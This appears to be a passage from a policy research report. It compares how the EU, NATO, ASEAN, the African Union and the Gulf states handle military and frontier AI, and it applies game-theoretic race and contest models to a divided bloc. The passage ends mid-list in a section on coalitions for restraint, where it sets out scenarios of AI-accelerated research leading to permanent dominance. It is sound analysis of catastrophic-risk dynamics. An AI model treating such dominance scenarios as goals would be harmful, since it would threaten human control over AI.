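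Release dates provide little evidence that the Act slows the leading developers. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 in Europe when the Act's duties were already in force. Some companies have withheld products from Europe, but often because of other laws. For example, Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from the Union in 2024 after a dispute over data protection. A late European launch also does not slow a model's development. The Commission has warned that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

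The Commission could enforce the restraint by ordering a developer to withdraw a leading model. European hospitals and security teams would then lose the kind of access that their governments spent June trying to recover. The more Europe depends on American models, the more such an order would harm Europeans, and the developers know this when they negotiate with the AI Office.

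## NATO, ASEAN, the African Union and the Gulf states compared

The European Union regulates and subsidises AI but leaves armies to its members. Divided defence authority could explain its approach to AI, but so could Europe's history, especially the single market its members spent decades building. Comparing the EU with four other groups of states helps separate the two explanations, because the members of those groups also control their own forces but share much less economic law.

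### NATO

NATO has 32 members, 23 of which also belong to the European Union. Unlike the Union, it has a standing military command. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American officer, runs Allied Command Operations from SHAPE, a headquarters in Belgium, and would direct allied forces in a war. Those forces belong to the member states, which decide when to put them under NATO command, and the alliance acts only by consensus. NATO's defence authority is therefore divided, like the Union's, although its officers have planned and trained together for more than 70 years.

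NATO members pay about 5 billion euros a year into common budgets, well under 1% of what they spend on defence. They also have a 1 billion euro venture capital fund for start-ups, the NATO Innovation Fund, and an agency, DIANA, that runs technology competitions, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. The fund is smaller than Mistral's 2025 funding round, and it also covers quantum technology and other fields besides AI.

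NATO cannot regulate markets, so it cannot require AI companies to test models or report accidents. The leading laboratories are in the United States, and no other NATO member has a developer at that level. Schwab and colleagues treat Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere as the borderline cases, and estimate that both train their models with less computing power than California's threshold for frontier AI.

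#### Buying Maven

On 25 March 2025 NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data, for use in Allied Command Operations, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. Commanders use Maven for intelligence, planning and choosing targets. The defence publisher Janes (2025) reports that the allies agreed to buy it without a competition and that the purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history.

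NATO's purchase of Maven is strong evidence that a group that decides by consensus can buy military AI quickly. But NATO had its own headquarters to equip and a member whose industry had a finished product, advantages the European Union lacks. Nine NATO countries were already using Maven.

In less than a year NATO connected 15 other systems to Maven, and staff have used it to build almost 50 applications, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have linked their products to it. European firms can therefore sell to NATO through Maven, but their products have to work with a platform that Palantir supplies.

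NATO's purchase equips its headquarters, but national armies still choose their own software. France tested a rival command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026, and the Dutch parliament asked for a replacement for Palantir within two years. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, said in an interview that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*.

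NATO depends on the United States for more than software. Stewart (2026), in *A European Way of War Without the United States*, compares American participation to the alliance's operating system, because it supplies the data, communications and planning that let forces from different countries fight together. If the United States withdrew, Europeans would still have many of the weapons but would struggle to use them as one force. NATO's common command works as well as it does partly because one member provides so much of what it needs.

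#### Shared principles and American policy

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with six principles for responsible use:

- lawfulness;
- responsibility and accountability;
- explainability and traceability;
- reliability;
- governability;
- bias mitigation.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI (NATO, 2024). A review board with members from governments, universities, companies and civil society oversees responsible use of AI, but NATO's principles for it are political commitments that no court enforces.

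ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that agreement on these principles depended on American leadership. European governments assumed that American policy would stay within the consensus and that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles. The second Trump administration has since set aside many of the concerns behind the strategy. A European army that wants an American targeting system to meet them can no longer rely on a shared policy and would have to write the requirements into the contract.

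NATO has put more weight on speed. Its 2025 action plan aims to get new technology into service within 24 months. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO leaders declared that they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models.

These plans need common software standards, and whoever writes the standards gains some of the control that a market regulator would have. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* cites the Government Reference Architecture, American software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and European manufacturers say they cannot see substantial parts of the code. American arms export rules cover some of the code, so Washington could limit exports of European drones built on the software.

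Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval.

ECFR wants all participating governments to be able to read the source code, and an independent multinational authority to certify and distribute it. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the European Union to build its own system with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine, which would be expensive.

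Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin (2026), in *Making defence European again*, propose that Europeans use NATO's command structure for operations and the European Union for funding, while smaller groups of states handle work that needs to move fast. AI software developed with the Union's money would then have to work on NATO's networks. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that the two organisations' approaches could drift apart without anyone managing the split, leaving allies less ready for a crisis.

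### ASEAN

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members and no common command. It decides by consensus, and its members pay equal contributions to a small secretariat, so the budget is limited by what the poorest can afford. Its joint military group is for disaster relief. In 2025 ASEAN planned naval exercises with the United States, China, India and South Korea, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). Because ASEAN trains with both the United States and China, it is unlikely to take a side in their AI race.

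ASEAN defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). They acknowledged that members' armed forces already use AI and named an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. They agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and recognised the need for safeguards on human control over the use of force.

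ASEAN members' practical commitments are to exchange experience, train together, do joint research and transfer technology on agreed terms. The commitments do not include a weapons ban, a fund or a plan for joint purchases. Unequal AI capabilities among members help to explain the emphasis on training. A report by the region's defence institutes, published by the Singapore research school RSIS, lists this inequality as a main challenge.

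No ASEAN member builds frontier models. The language on human control in ASEAN's statement resembles the European Union's position on autonomous weapons, but ASEAN has neither the Union's market law nor its defence funds. Governments that keep command of their forces can easily agree on a principle that each will interpret for itself.

### The African Union

The African Union has 55 members. Its Peace and Security Council can authorise peace missions, and member states provide the troops. The Union has its own peace fund, but outside donors, including the European Union, have paid much of the cost of its missions.

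In June 2024 the Council gave the African Union's executive, the Commission, a long list of tasks on AI, set out in the African Union's *Communiqué* (2024). They included developing frameworks for the responsible use of AI in military operations and setting up an advisory group that would report every six months. The Council also asked a legal expert to prepare a common African position on how the laws of war apply to AI, and asked the Commission to prepare a broader one on peace and security.

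A ministerial meeting in March 2025 also called for an African charter on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*. By April 2026 the advisory group was at work, but the broader common position was still unfinished after 22 months. In the African Union's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers asked the Commission to speed up work on the position. They also supported "meaningful human control" and asked for an African AI fund, which does not yet exist.

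Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April meeting as the start of a more realistic approach. But they want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and AI-driven drone warfare, since drones are already common in African conflicts.

The African Union also has trouble turning agreements into law. In 2024 its Council was still urging members to ratify a cybersecurity convention it had adopted ten years earlier. AI regulation is moving faster in individual countries. Schwab and colleagues found that the duties Kenya and Nigeria were drafting for AI providers were among the most demanding in their sample.

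No African country builds frontier models, and divided defence authority is a poor explanation for that. Nearly half of the continent's people have no electricity, and ministers also named shortages of computing power, data and expertise.

### The Gulf Cooperation Council

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) consists of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. On paper, it is closer to a common defence than the European Union is. Its members signed a joint defence agreement in 2000 and approved a unified military command in 2013, as Alhurra recounts. The command is based in Riyadh. The Stimson Center's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security* describes the older joint force, Peninsula Shield, as largely symbolic.

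Iran's attacks on Gulf states in 2026 tested these arrangements. The council presented a united message, but Oman stressed mediation and neutrality while others took a firmer line, and each government kept the final decision on military action, according to News On AIR (2026).

The GCC has no known common programme for military AI. Its richest members have concentrated on computing power, which they pay for through national wealth funds and state-backed companies. Saudi Arabia and the UAE reached separate agreements with the United States in May 2025 and compete with each other for chips, Middle East Eye reports. The Saudi company Humain planned to install up to 1,000 megawatts of AMD and Nvidia systems over five years, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*.

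The chips arrived slowly because each shipment needed an American licence. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42, its Emirati counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each if they met security and reporting requirements (Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Each allowance is about a third of what one European gigafactory would hold, or three times the capacity of EFAI, the European research laboratory.

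On 14 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing allies, which removed the limits on the UAE's chip purchases, but left Saudi Arabia under the old rules. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) predicts that Saudi Arabia will seek the same treatment.

The UAE has released a reasoning model, K2 Think, but no Gulf state has a developer at the frontier. Just Security notes that most new deals in the region are for applying existing AI, not training leading models. The war has made data centres riskier to build and insure. Iranian drones and missiles hit several in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers there had been offline for more than four months by late July. Some Gulf money is going abroad, including to a data centre in Paris that Mistral will use.

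In October 2026 Saudi Arabia proposed that GCC members link their digital networks and pool computing power, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026). The proposal came 17 months after the national deals.

### Which effects come from divided defence authority

| Bloc | Shared command | Shared budget | Market power | Frontier capacity | Observed behaviour |
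|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No standing force | About €1 billion a year for defence research, plus loans | Strong | None | Regulates civilian AI, funds research, buys American models |
| NATO | Yes, but members decide when to use it | About €5 billion a year, plus a €1 billion innovation fund | None | United States only | Adopts American systems quickly, sets voluntary principles |
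| ASEAN | None | Very small | Weak | None | Agrees principles, shares training |
| African Union | Peace missions only | Small, with outside donors | Weak | None | Drafts common positions |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | Yes, but largely untested | No known AI fund | Weak | None | Members make rival computing deals |

In all five groups, national governments keep the decision to use force, and common positions on military AI are either principles or limits on the use of shared funds. None of the groups can enforce a limit on a member's army. Divided defence authority most plausibly explains this pattern, since it holds for rich and poor groups with very different histories.

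Members also tend to deal separately with outside powers when the stakes are high. The Netherlands negotiated with the United States over ASML, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia did so over chips. This lets an outside power favour one member over another. The United States did this in the Gulf in July 2026, and its withdrawn chip rule would have done the same in the European Union.

Of these blocs, only the European Union has binding rules for AI developers. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) also has a customs union, but it takes its main decisions unanimously and has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to fine companies. Both blocs leave defence to their members, so this difference comes from Europe's history of economic integration.

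Frontier AI capacity depends more on capital, computing power and successful technology companies than on how a bloc organises its defence. NATO contains the leading laboratories even though its members keep their own armies, while Britain and Japan each have a single defence ministry and no frontier laboratory.

Divided authority does not by itself lead to restraint. Gulf governments have sought as many chips as they could get, and NATO is trying to adopt AI faster.

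Five cases are enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that consensus always makes military purchases slow, but far too few to measure how much divided authority matters. Members of all five blocs have kept national control of their forces, so the comparison includes no bloc with a single defence authority. The European Union and NATO also share most of their members, so they are not fully separate cases. Poverty could explain the African Union's slow progress as well as divided command could. NATO's fast purchase of Maven could be due to its integrated command or to American leadership, but NATO has never had one without the other, so these cases cannot show which mattered.

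## Representing a divided bloc in a model of an AI race

A researcher can isolate the effect of divided defence authority in a model by changing only that feature. Comparing real blocs cannot isolate it, because they all have divided authority. Several models of an AI race use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. Most have two players, usually the United States and China, so a researcher adding the European Union must first decide how many players it is.

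### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

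A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

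- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier. The expected loss is ε/n.

The two balance when s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, all teams take full precautions.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability x, and its equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. In the third, everyone's capability is public. The top team always wins, and its safety level is s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

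The table applies the formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1. The last column adds the Union's 27 members to the United States and China.

| What teams know | Disaster risk, 2 teams | 3 teams | 29 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 93% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 93% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 93% |

Extra teams always increase the risk in the third case. In the first case they increase it only once en exceeds μ, because the risk is zero until then. In the second case they can reduce it when skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat two others than one. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. More information usually raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

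### One team, 27 or none

All teams draw their capability from the same range, so each is equally likely to win. If the Union counts as 27 of 29 teams, some member state wins 93% of the time, which is absurd. If it counts as one team of three, it wins a third of the time, which is still far too high for a bloc without a frontier developer.

The evidence best fits a model in which the EU has no team in the race. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and therefore cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, though it can still influence how companies deploy models in its market. The EU also has no team if teams are companies instead of countries. The United States has at least three companies at the frontier and China has several close behind, but the French company Mistral is not yet near enough to count.

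This affects one of the best-known recommendations in *Racing to the Precipice*, that teams should merge. Merging two frontier laboratories removes a competitor from the race, but if member states without a frontier laboratory pool their money in one, as seven of them are doing with the European Future AI Initiative, success would add a competitor. In the table's first row, a third team would raise the risk from zero to 33% with enmity at 1, but would add no risk with enmity at 0.5.

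A newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a different answer. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. A European laboratory well behind the leaders would therefore add no direct risk. It could still affect the leader's pace, because in one equilibrium the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, and a rival close behind would shorten the pause.

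European research does not look like the work of a single team either. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traces how closely countries' AI research is connected and finds that Europe is developing a core and a periphery, and that the main centres are moving apart. Germany is moving closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and the Netherlands are becoming more connected to both. A modeller who treated the Union as one team would have to give it a single level of enmity towards each rival, although its members' ties to those rivals differ.

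### A contest model of entry

The Armstrong model takes the teams as given, so it cannot explain why a rich bloc has no team. A contest model can explain this, because each player's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort, and effort costs money. The example below uses invented numbers.

Player i spends x_i, and all players together spend S. The player wins with probability x_i/S and values winning at v_i, its stake. Its expected gain is v_i × x_i/S − x_i. The solution takes four steps:

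1. One more unit of effort raises the player's chance of winning by (S − x_i)/S².
2. The player stops when that unit brings in exactly what it costs, so v_i(S − x_i)/S² = 1. Rearranging gives x_i = S(1 − S/v_i).
3. Adding this up over all n active players gives S = (n − 1)/sum(1/v_i).
4. A player whose stake is no larger than what the others already spend loses money on its first unit, so it stays out.

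*Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) solves the general version, in which players can also differ in ability. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) shows that a contest with unequal stakes has only one equilibrium of this kind, so a modeller's results do not depend on choosing among several.

If two rivals each have a stake of 100, the sum of 1/v_i is 0.02, so total spending S is 50 and each rival spends 25. A third player enters only if its stake is above 50.

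| Bloc's stake | Bloc's effort | Each rival's effort | Total effort | Bloc's chance of winning | Bloc's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33% | 11.1 |

#### Why the bloc acts on its largest member's stake

Suppose the bloc has five members with a stake of 20 each, or 100 in total. If the prize is shared, for example because a European frontier model would protect all five from a cut-off, each member benefits regardless of who paid. A member that spends more raises the bloc's chance of winning for everyone but counts only its own stake of 20. Since 20 is below 50, no member spends anything, and the bloc stays out even though it would gain 11.1 as a whole by entering.

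When members have unequal stakes, the one with the highest stake might be the only one to spend. It spends until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. That unit is worth less than its cost to every other member, so the others spend nothing. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) proves this for contests between two groups with a constant cost per unit of effort. *Optimal Group Contest* (Lee and Song) describes the same result, from Baik's earlier work, as an extreme free-riding problem.

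Real stakes are hard to measure, but economic output gives a rough guide. Germany produces about a quarter of the Union's output, so its stake would be about 25 if the Union's were 100. The seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative produce about two-thirds. If they decided as one, with a stake of 65, they would spend 7.4, win 13% of the time and gain only 1.1 on net. A fixed cost larger than that, such as assembling a research team before training starts, would keep them out.

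*The alliance formation puzzle in contests with capacity-constraints* points out that free-riding saves allies money and harms them only when it lowers their chance of winning enough to outweigh the savings. Here the five members save 22.2 by staying out and give up an expected prize of 33.3. The net loss of 11.1 is about 2.2 per member, which gives no single government much reason to push for reform.

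The rivals have a stronger interest in the bloc staying divided, because each rival's net gain falls from 25 to 11.1 if a united bloc enters. Total effort rises by a third, even though each rival puts in slightly less, so a united Europe would make the race more intense.

### Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the same reasoning to military spending. It concluded that allies spend too little on their common defence and that the larger members pay more than their proportional share, and it supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. University of Warwick lecture notes explain the second conclusion by pointing out that the smaller a country is, the more protection it receives from others' spending compared with what it could buy itself. The theory therefore predicts that larger economies spend a higher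 share of their output on defence.

Recent European spending does not fit that prediction well. Poland and the three Baltic states spend a higher share of their output on defence than Germany, a much larger economy. Distance from Russia explains this better than economic size does. In the contest model, those countries have more at stake relative to their size. The stakes in frontier AI may not follow the same pattern, because a country near Russia needs drones and shells now and may gain little from a European AI model that arrives in 2030.

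*A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden-sharing* (Boyer, 1990) lists four assumptions behind the theory: defence benefits all allies equally, allies decide without consulting one another, they produce only one shared good, and they are all equally efficient at producing it. None holds in the Union. Governments negotiate their military priorities together, and the common good includes research and computing as well as weapons. The Netherlands is far better than any other member at making chip equipment, while France is the strongest in language models. A sensible division of labour would let each member contribute what it does best, so a country that spends little on AI models is not necessarily free-riding.

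Critics summarised by E-International Relations add that large allies get private benefits from their extra spending, such as influence over other allies, orders for their own arms companies, and forces they can use for national purposes.

Laboratory experiments in *Brothers in Arms*, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, also suggest that the theory exaggerates. People fought contests in alliances, and free-riding was "far less pronounced" than standard theory predicts, even when allies could not communicate. The result may not carry over to governments, because people in a laboratory risk small sums of their own, while a finance minister has to defend spending to voters. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys other problems that allies face, including tight budgets and hold-up, in which a member holds back because it fears that its partners will take most of the gains. Hold-up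 fits the European Defence Fund's long negotiations over who may use the results of the work it funds.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the basic model, a divided bloc spends nothing on the shared prize. European governments do spend something, so at least one of the model's assumptions is too simple.

#### Rising costs

In the basic model, every unit of effort costs the same. But for a government, the first million euros for AI is much easier to find than the tenth billion. Suppose instead that the cost of one more unit starts at zero and rises in proportion to effort, at a rate k for each rival and for the bloc as a whole. For a member with a fifth of the bloc's economy, this cost rises five times as fast.

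If X is the bloc's total effort, each member now spends until 20(S − X)/S² = 5k × x. Adding up the five members gives X = 20(S − X)/(kS²). For a united bloc, the 20 becomes 100. Every member spends something, because its first units of effort cost almost nothing. The divided bloc wins about 13% of the time and the united bloc 33%, whatever the value of k. Rising marginal costs therefore bring the divided bloc into the race but leave most of the gap between it and a united bloc.

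This result assumes that the members' efforts add up. Baik and Lee note that other models count only a group's strongest contribution, or only its weakest. Training a frontier model is closer to the strongest-contribution case, because developers cannot easily combine seven distant computing sites for one run. In that case, the divided bloc's chance would fall to less than 4%. A shared air defence network is closer to the weakest-contribution case, because an attacker looks for the least protected member.

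#### Private gains to national firms

A government that buys AI from a domestic company gets back part of the money in taxes, jobs and export earnings. If it values those returns at 30 cents per euro, each euro it spends costs it 70 cents, and a member with a stake of 20 acts as if its stake were 20/0.7, or about 29. This effective stake, the stake divided by the real cost of a unit of effort, is the number to compare with 50. To enter, a member with a stake of 20 would need returns of more than 60 cents per euro.

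Private gains help explain why France has an agreement with Mistral and Germany has ordered drones from Helsing and Stark. They also lead governments to support national champions, which raises spending without pooling it.

#### Rules that match members' contributions

A common budget can add m euros to every euro that a member spends. The member's euro then buys 1 + m units of effort. The member also pays a fifth of the common budget, so each euro it spends costs it 1 + m/5 in total, and its effective stake is 20(1 + m)/(1 + m/5). This stake exceeds 50 only if m is more than 3, and it approaches 100, the united bloc's stake, as m grows. A government that ignored its share of the budget would still need m above 1.5 for its effective stake to exceed 50.

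The Union's current matching rates are lower. National governments must at least match its contribution to a gigafactory, so m is at most 1 and the effective stake is 33. The European Defence Fund pays no more than 55% of a prototype's cost, so m is at most about 1.2. The Fund's research grants can cover the full cost, but they come from a fixed budget. A match encourages extra national spending only while the common budget has money left. The incentives for joint purchases have the same limit.

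#### Access bought from a rival

In the basic model the losers get nothing, but Europeans already buy access to American AI models. If access to the winner's AI is worth a fraction a of the stake v, only (1 − a)v depends on winning. A united bloc with a stake of 100 stays out of the race if a is at least a half.

Access is worth less if the seller might withdraw it. Suppose a is 0.6, so a united bloc prefers to buy. After the June 2026 cut-off, the bloc might decide that it has a one-in-four chance of losing access when access matters most. The value of access then falls to 0.45, the effective stake rises from 40 to 55, and the bloc enters the race. It would spend only 2.5 and win about 5% of the time, so even a united Europe might respond to such a shock with a small programme.

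A bloc that acted on a stake of 20 would not enter the race, even if access were worthless. This may be one reason why the cut-off led to negotiations over access but not to a large new budget. Another possible reason is that the models became available again after 18 days.

### Veto players and delay

A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed to change policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea to compare political systems, and argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. The European Union has 27 veto players in joint defence decisions, one for each member state.

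If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all 27 accept is 0.95 to the power of 27, or about 25%. The chance that the proposal passes under the Union's qualified majority rule is above 99%. If leaders tried again at each of their four regular meetings a year, a unanimous decision would take about a year on average.

In practice, governments' votes are not independent, because governments bargain. A government can agree to a decision in exchange for something else it wants, so a veto may lead to concessions without blocking the decision. The treaty also lets a government abstain without stopping the others. For both reasons, the 25% estimate is too pessimistic, although bargaining takes time.

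Some members may also dislike the prize. In Baik and Lee's model, each group contains people whom winning would harm, such as residents who do not want an airport in their region, and in one equilibrium these people spend money to make their own group lose. A militarily neutral member state might likewise object to a joint military AI programme, but it could vote against the programme with almost no spending.

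A euro spent two years late might buy half as much competitive progress if rivals use that time to improve their models. A united bloc with a stake of 100 would then have an effective stake of 50, which is at the threshold, and would stay out. A bloc with a single army would also be at the threshold if it paid twice as much as its rivals for the same progress.

The speed of a bloc's response also affects deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A bloc that sees a breach at once but needs a year to agree on a response would probably give its rival a similar opportunity.

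A government that spends its own money, as France did with Mistral, avoids vetoes and delay, but it takes only its own stake into account. A joint programme can reflect the stakes of all members, but it needs their agreement. A programme run by a small group of states is a compromise between the two.

### Which Union mechanisms change which parameter

| Mechanism | What it changes in the model | Main limit |
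|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund grants and gigafactory subsidies | The match rate m | Fixed budgets and low rates |
| SAFE defence loans | The cost of effort, by spreading payments over decades | Governments must repay the money |
| National contracts with home companies | Private gains | They do not pool effort |
| Laboratories shared by a few states | The stake on which the group acts | Members must still agree on who pays |
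| Unanimity on defence and the long-term budget | Delay | Abstention and bargaining soften it |
| The Commission's planned guidance on access to foreign models | The value of bought access, a | Companies need not follow it |
| Dutch export licences | A rival's costs | One government decides |
| The AI Act | The safety level s of teams that sell in the Union | It exempts purely military systems |

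The first three rows and the shared laboratories raise the bloc's effort. Better access to American models lowers it, because a bloc with reliable access has less to gain from winning. The Commission subsidises European computing while trying to secure that access, so its two policies have opposite effects on effort. Pursuing both is reasonable as insurance, but a modeller who gave the Union one aim would not capture it.

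The last two rows describe effects on the rivals. If Dutch controls made progress 25% more expensive for one rival, its effective stake would fall from 100 to 80. The two rivals would then spend 44.4 in total instead of 50, so a third player could enter with a smaller stake. The Armstrong model represents the effect of the AI Act. With three teams that know nothing about capabilities, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.67. A rule that required all three to choose at least 0.8 would cut the risk of disaster from 33% to 20%.

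### Models that treat countries as single players

Recent models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most cognitive work, usually treat a country as one decision-maker. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the RAND research institute, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B from adopting it. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

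A country gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 10. If B is 20, the left side is 16 and both countries race. If B is 60, it falls to 8 and mutual caution becomes stable, although a mutual race remains stable too. Good access for the loser can therefore help prevent a race, much as it keeps a potential entrant out of the contest above.

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. This is a strong assumption for the United States, where private companies lead AI development. It fails in two ways for the European Union, because the Commission cannot direct Mistral and does not command the armies that would use Mistral's models.

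*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the second country to deploy gets almost nothing. Because a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, so even an enormous danger does not deter them. Tan finds that sharing the prize could remove the incentive to deploy first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result by assuming that each economy values its capability relative to its rival's, so any pause looks like a loss of security.

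Others dispute this logic. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states that put survival first face a trust dilemma, in which both prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that an actor races if it is mainly trying to reach AGI before others. Most European programmes aim at adoption or independence, so the Union would not be racing by this definition. Even a race between the superpowers may be less certain than the models assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, shows that accumulating risks could create conditions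 for cooperation.

#### The moratorium model of May 2026

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose to stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The result depends on four quantities:

- the leader's advantage in capability, Δ;
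- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of a catastrophe, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result less predictable.

When neither state is ahead, the prize for winning (W) is 1 and σ = 0.1, the model's formulas give two thresholds. If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller prize therefore makes a moratorium easier.

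When one state is ahead, the other has more reason to race. If the leader's advantage is 0.3, twice the boost that a state gets from racing, the leader pauses however low the cost is, but the laggard races unless the cost exceeds about 3.9.

If a modeller treated the Union as that laggard, the model would predict that it races harder and more recklessly than the United States, but the Union does not. The prediction fails mainly because this model includes the danger of racing but not its expense. The same is true of the Armstrong model, which fixes each team's capability in advance, and of Fudenberg and Koh's, which has no direct cost of development. Leaving out the expense matters little for two superpowers already at the frontier, but a great deal for a possible third player like Europe, which the expense keeps from getting there.

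Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two players by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent. They also list "nested games" as a limitation, because a nation's decisions come from many people with their own aims. Their example is an American president thinking about the next election. The European Union adds another layer, because each of its 27 governments faces its own voters before it bargains with the other 26.

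#### A model with two stages

A more realistic model would have two stages. In the first, the members choose how much to contribute to a joint effort, given their stakes, the match rate, the likely delay and the value of the access they could buy instead. In the second, the players that enter the race compete under rules like those of Armstrong and colleagues or the moratorium model. If the bloc stays out, it can still buy whatever access the winner sells, and it still suffers any catastrophe that the race causes.

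The model needs separate first stages for civilian and military AI, because delays are shorter and members' money is easier to match on the civilian side. The bloc could then enter a civilian contest and stay out of a military one, or leave the military one to a single member such as France.

The first stage can also be tested. If the contest model is right, joint spending should stay low while the match rate is low and rise sharply once the rate passes a threshold. If the model with rising costs is right, spending should grow steadily with the match rate. The Union's budget for 2028 to 2034 could provide some evidence if it changes the match rates for computing centres and defence research, although wars and elections will also affect spending.

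## Can a bloc lead a coalition for restraint

A bloc that stays out of the AI race would still suffer any catastrophe the race caused, so it has a reason to form a coalition for restraint. The most detailed plan for starting such a coalition without the United States and China comes from researchers who first asked what middle powers could do alone. Middle powers are countries that cannot match those two in frontier AI.

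### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, consider what would happen if AI took over most AI research. Whoever had the best AI would then improve it fastest, and the leader's advantage would grow until no rival could resist it. Unless states agree to prevent this, Amadori and colleagues expect one of three outcomes:

- one superpower gains permanent dominance;
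- a superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war;
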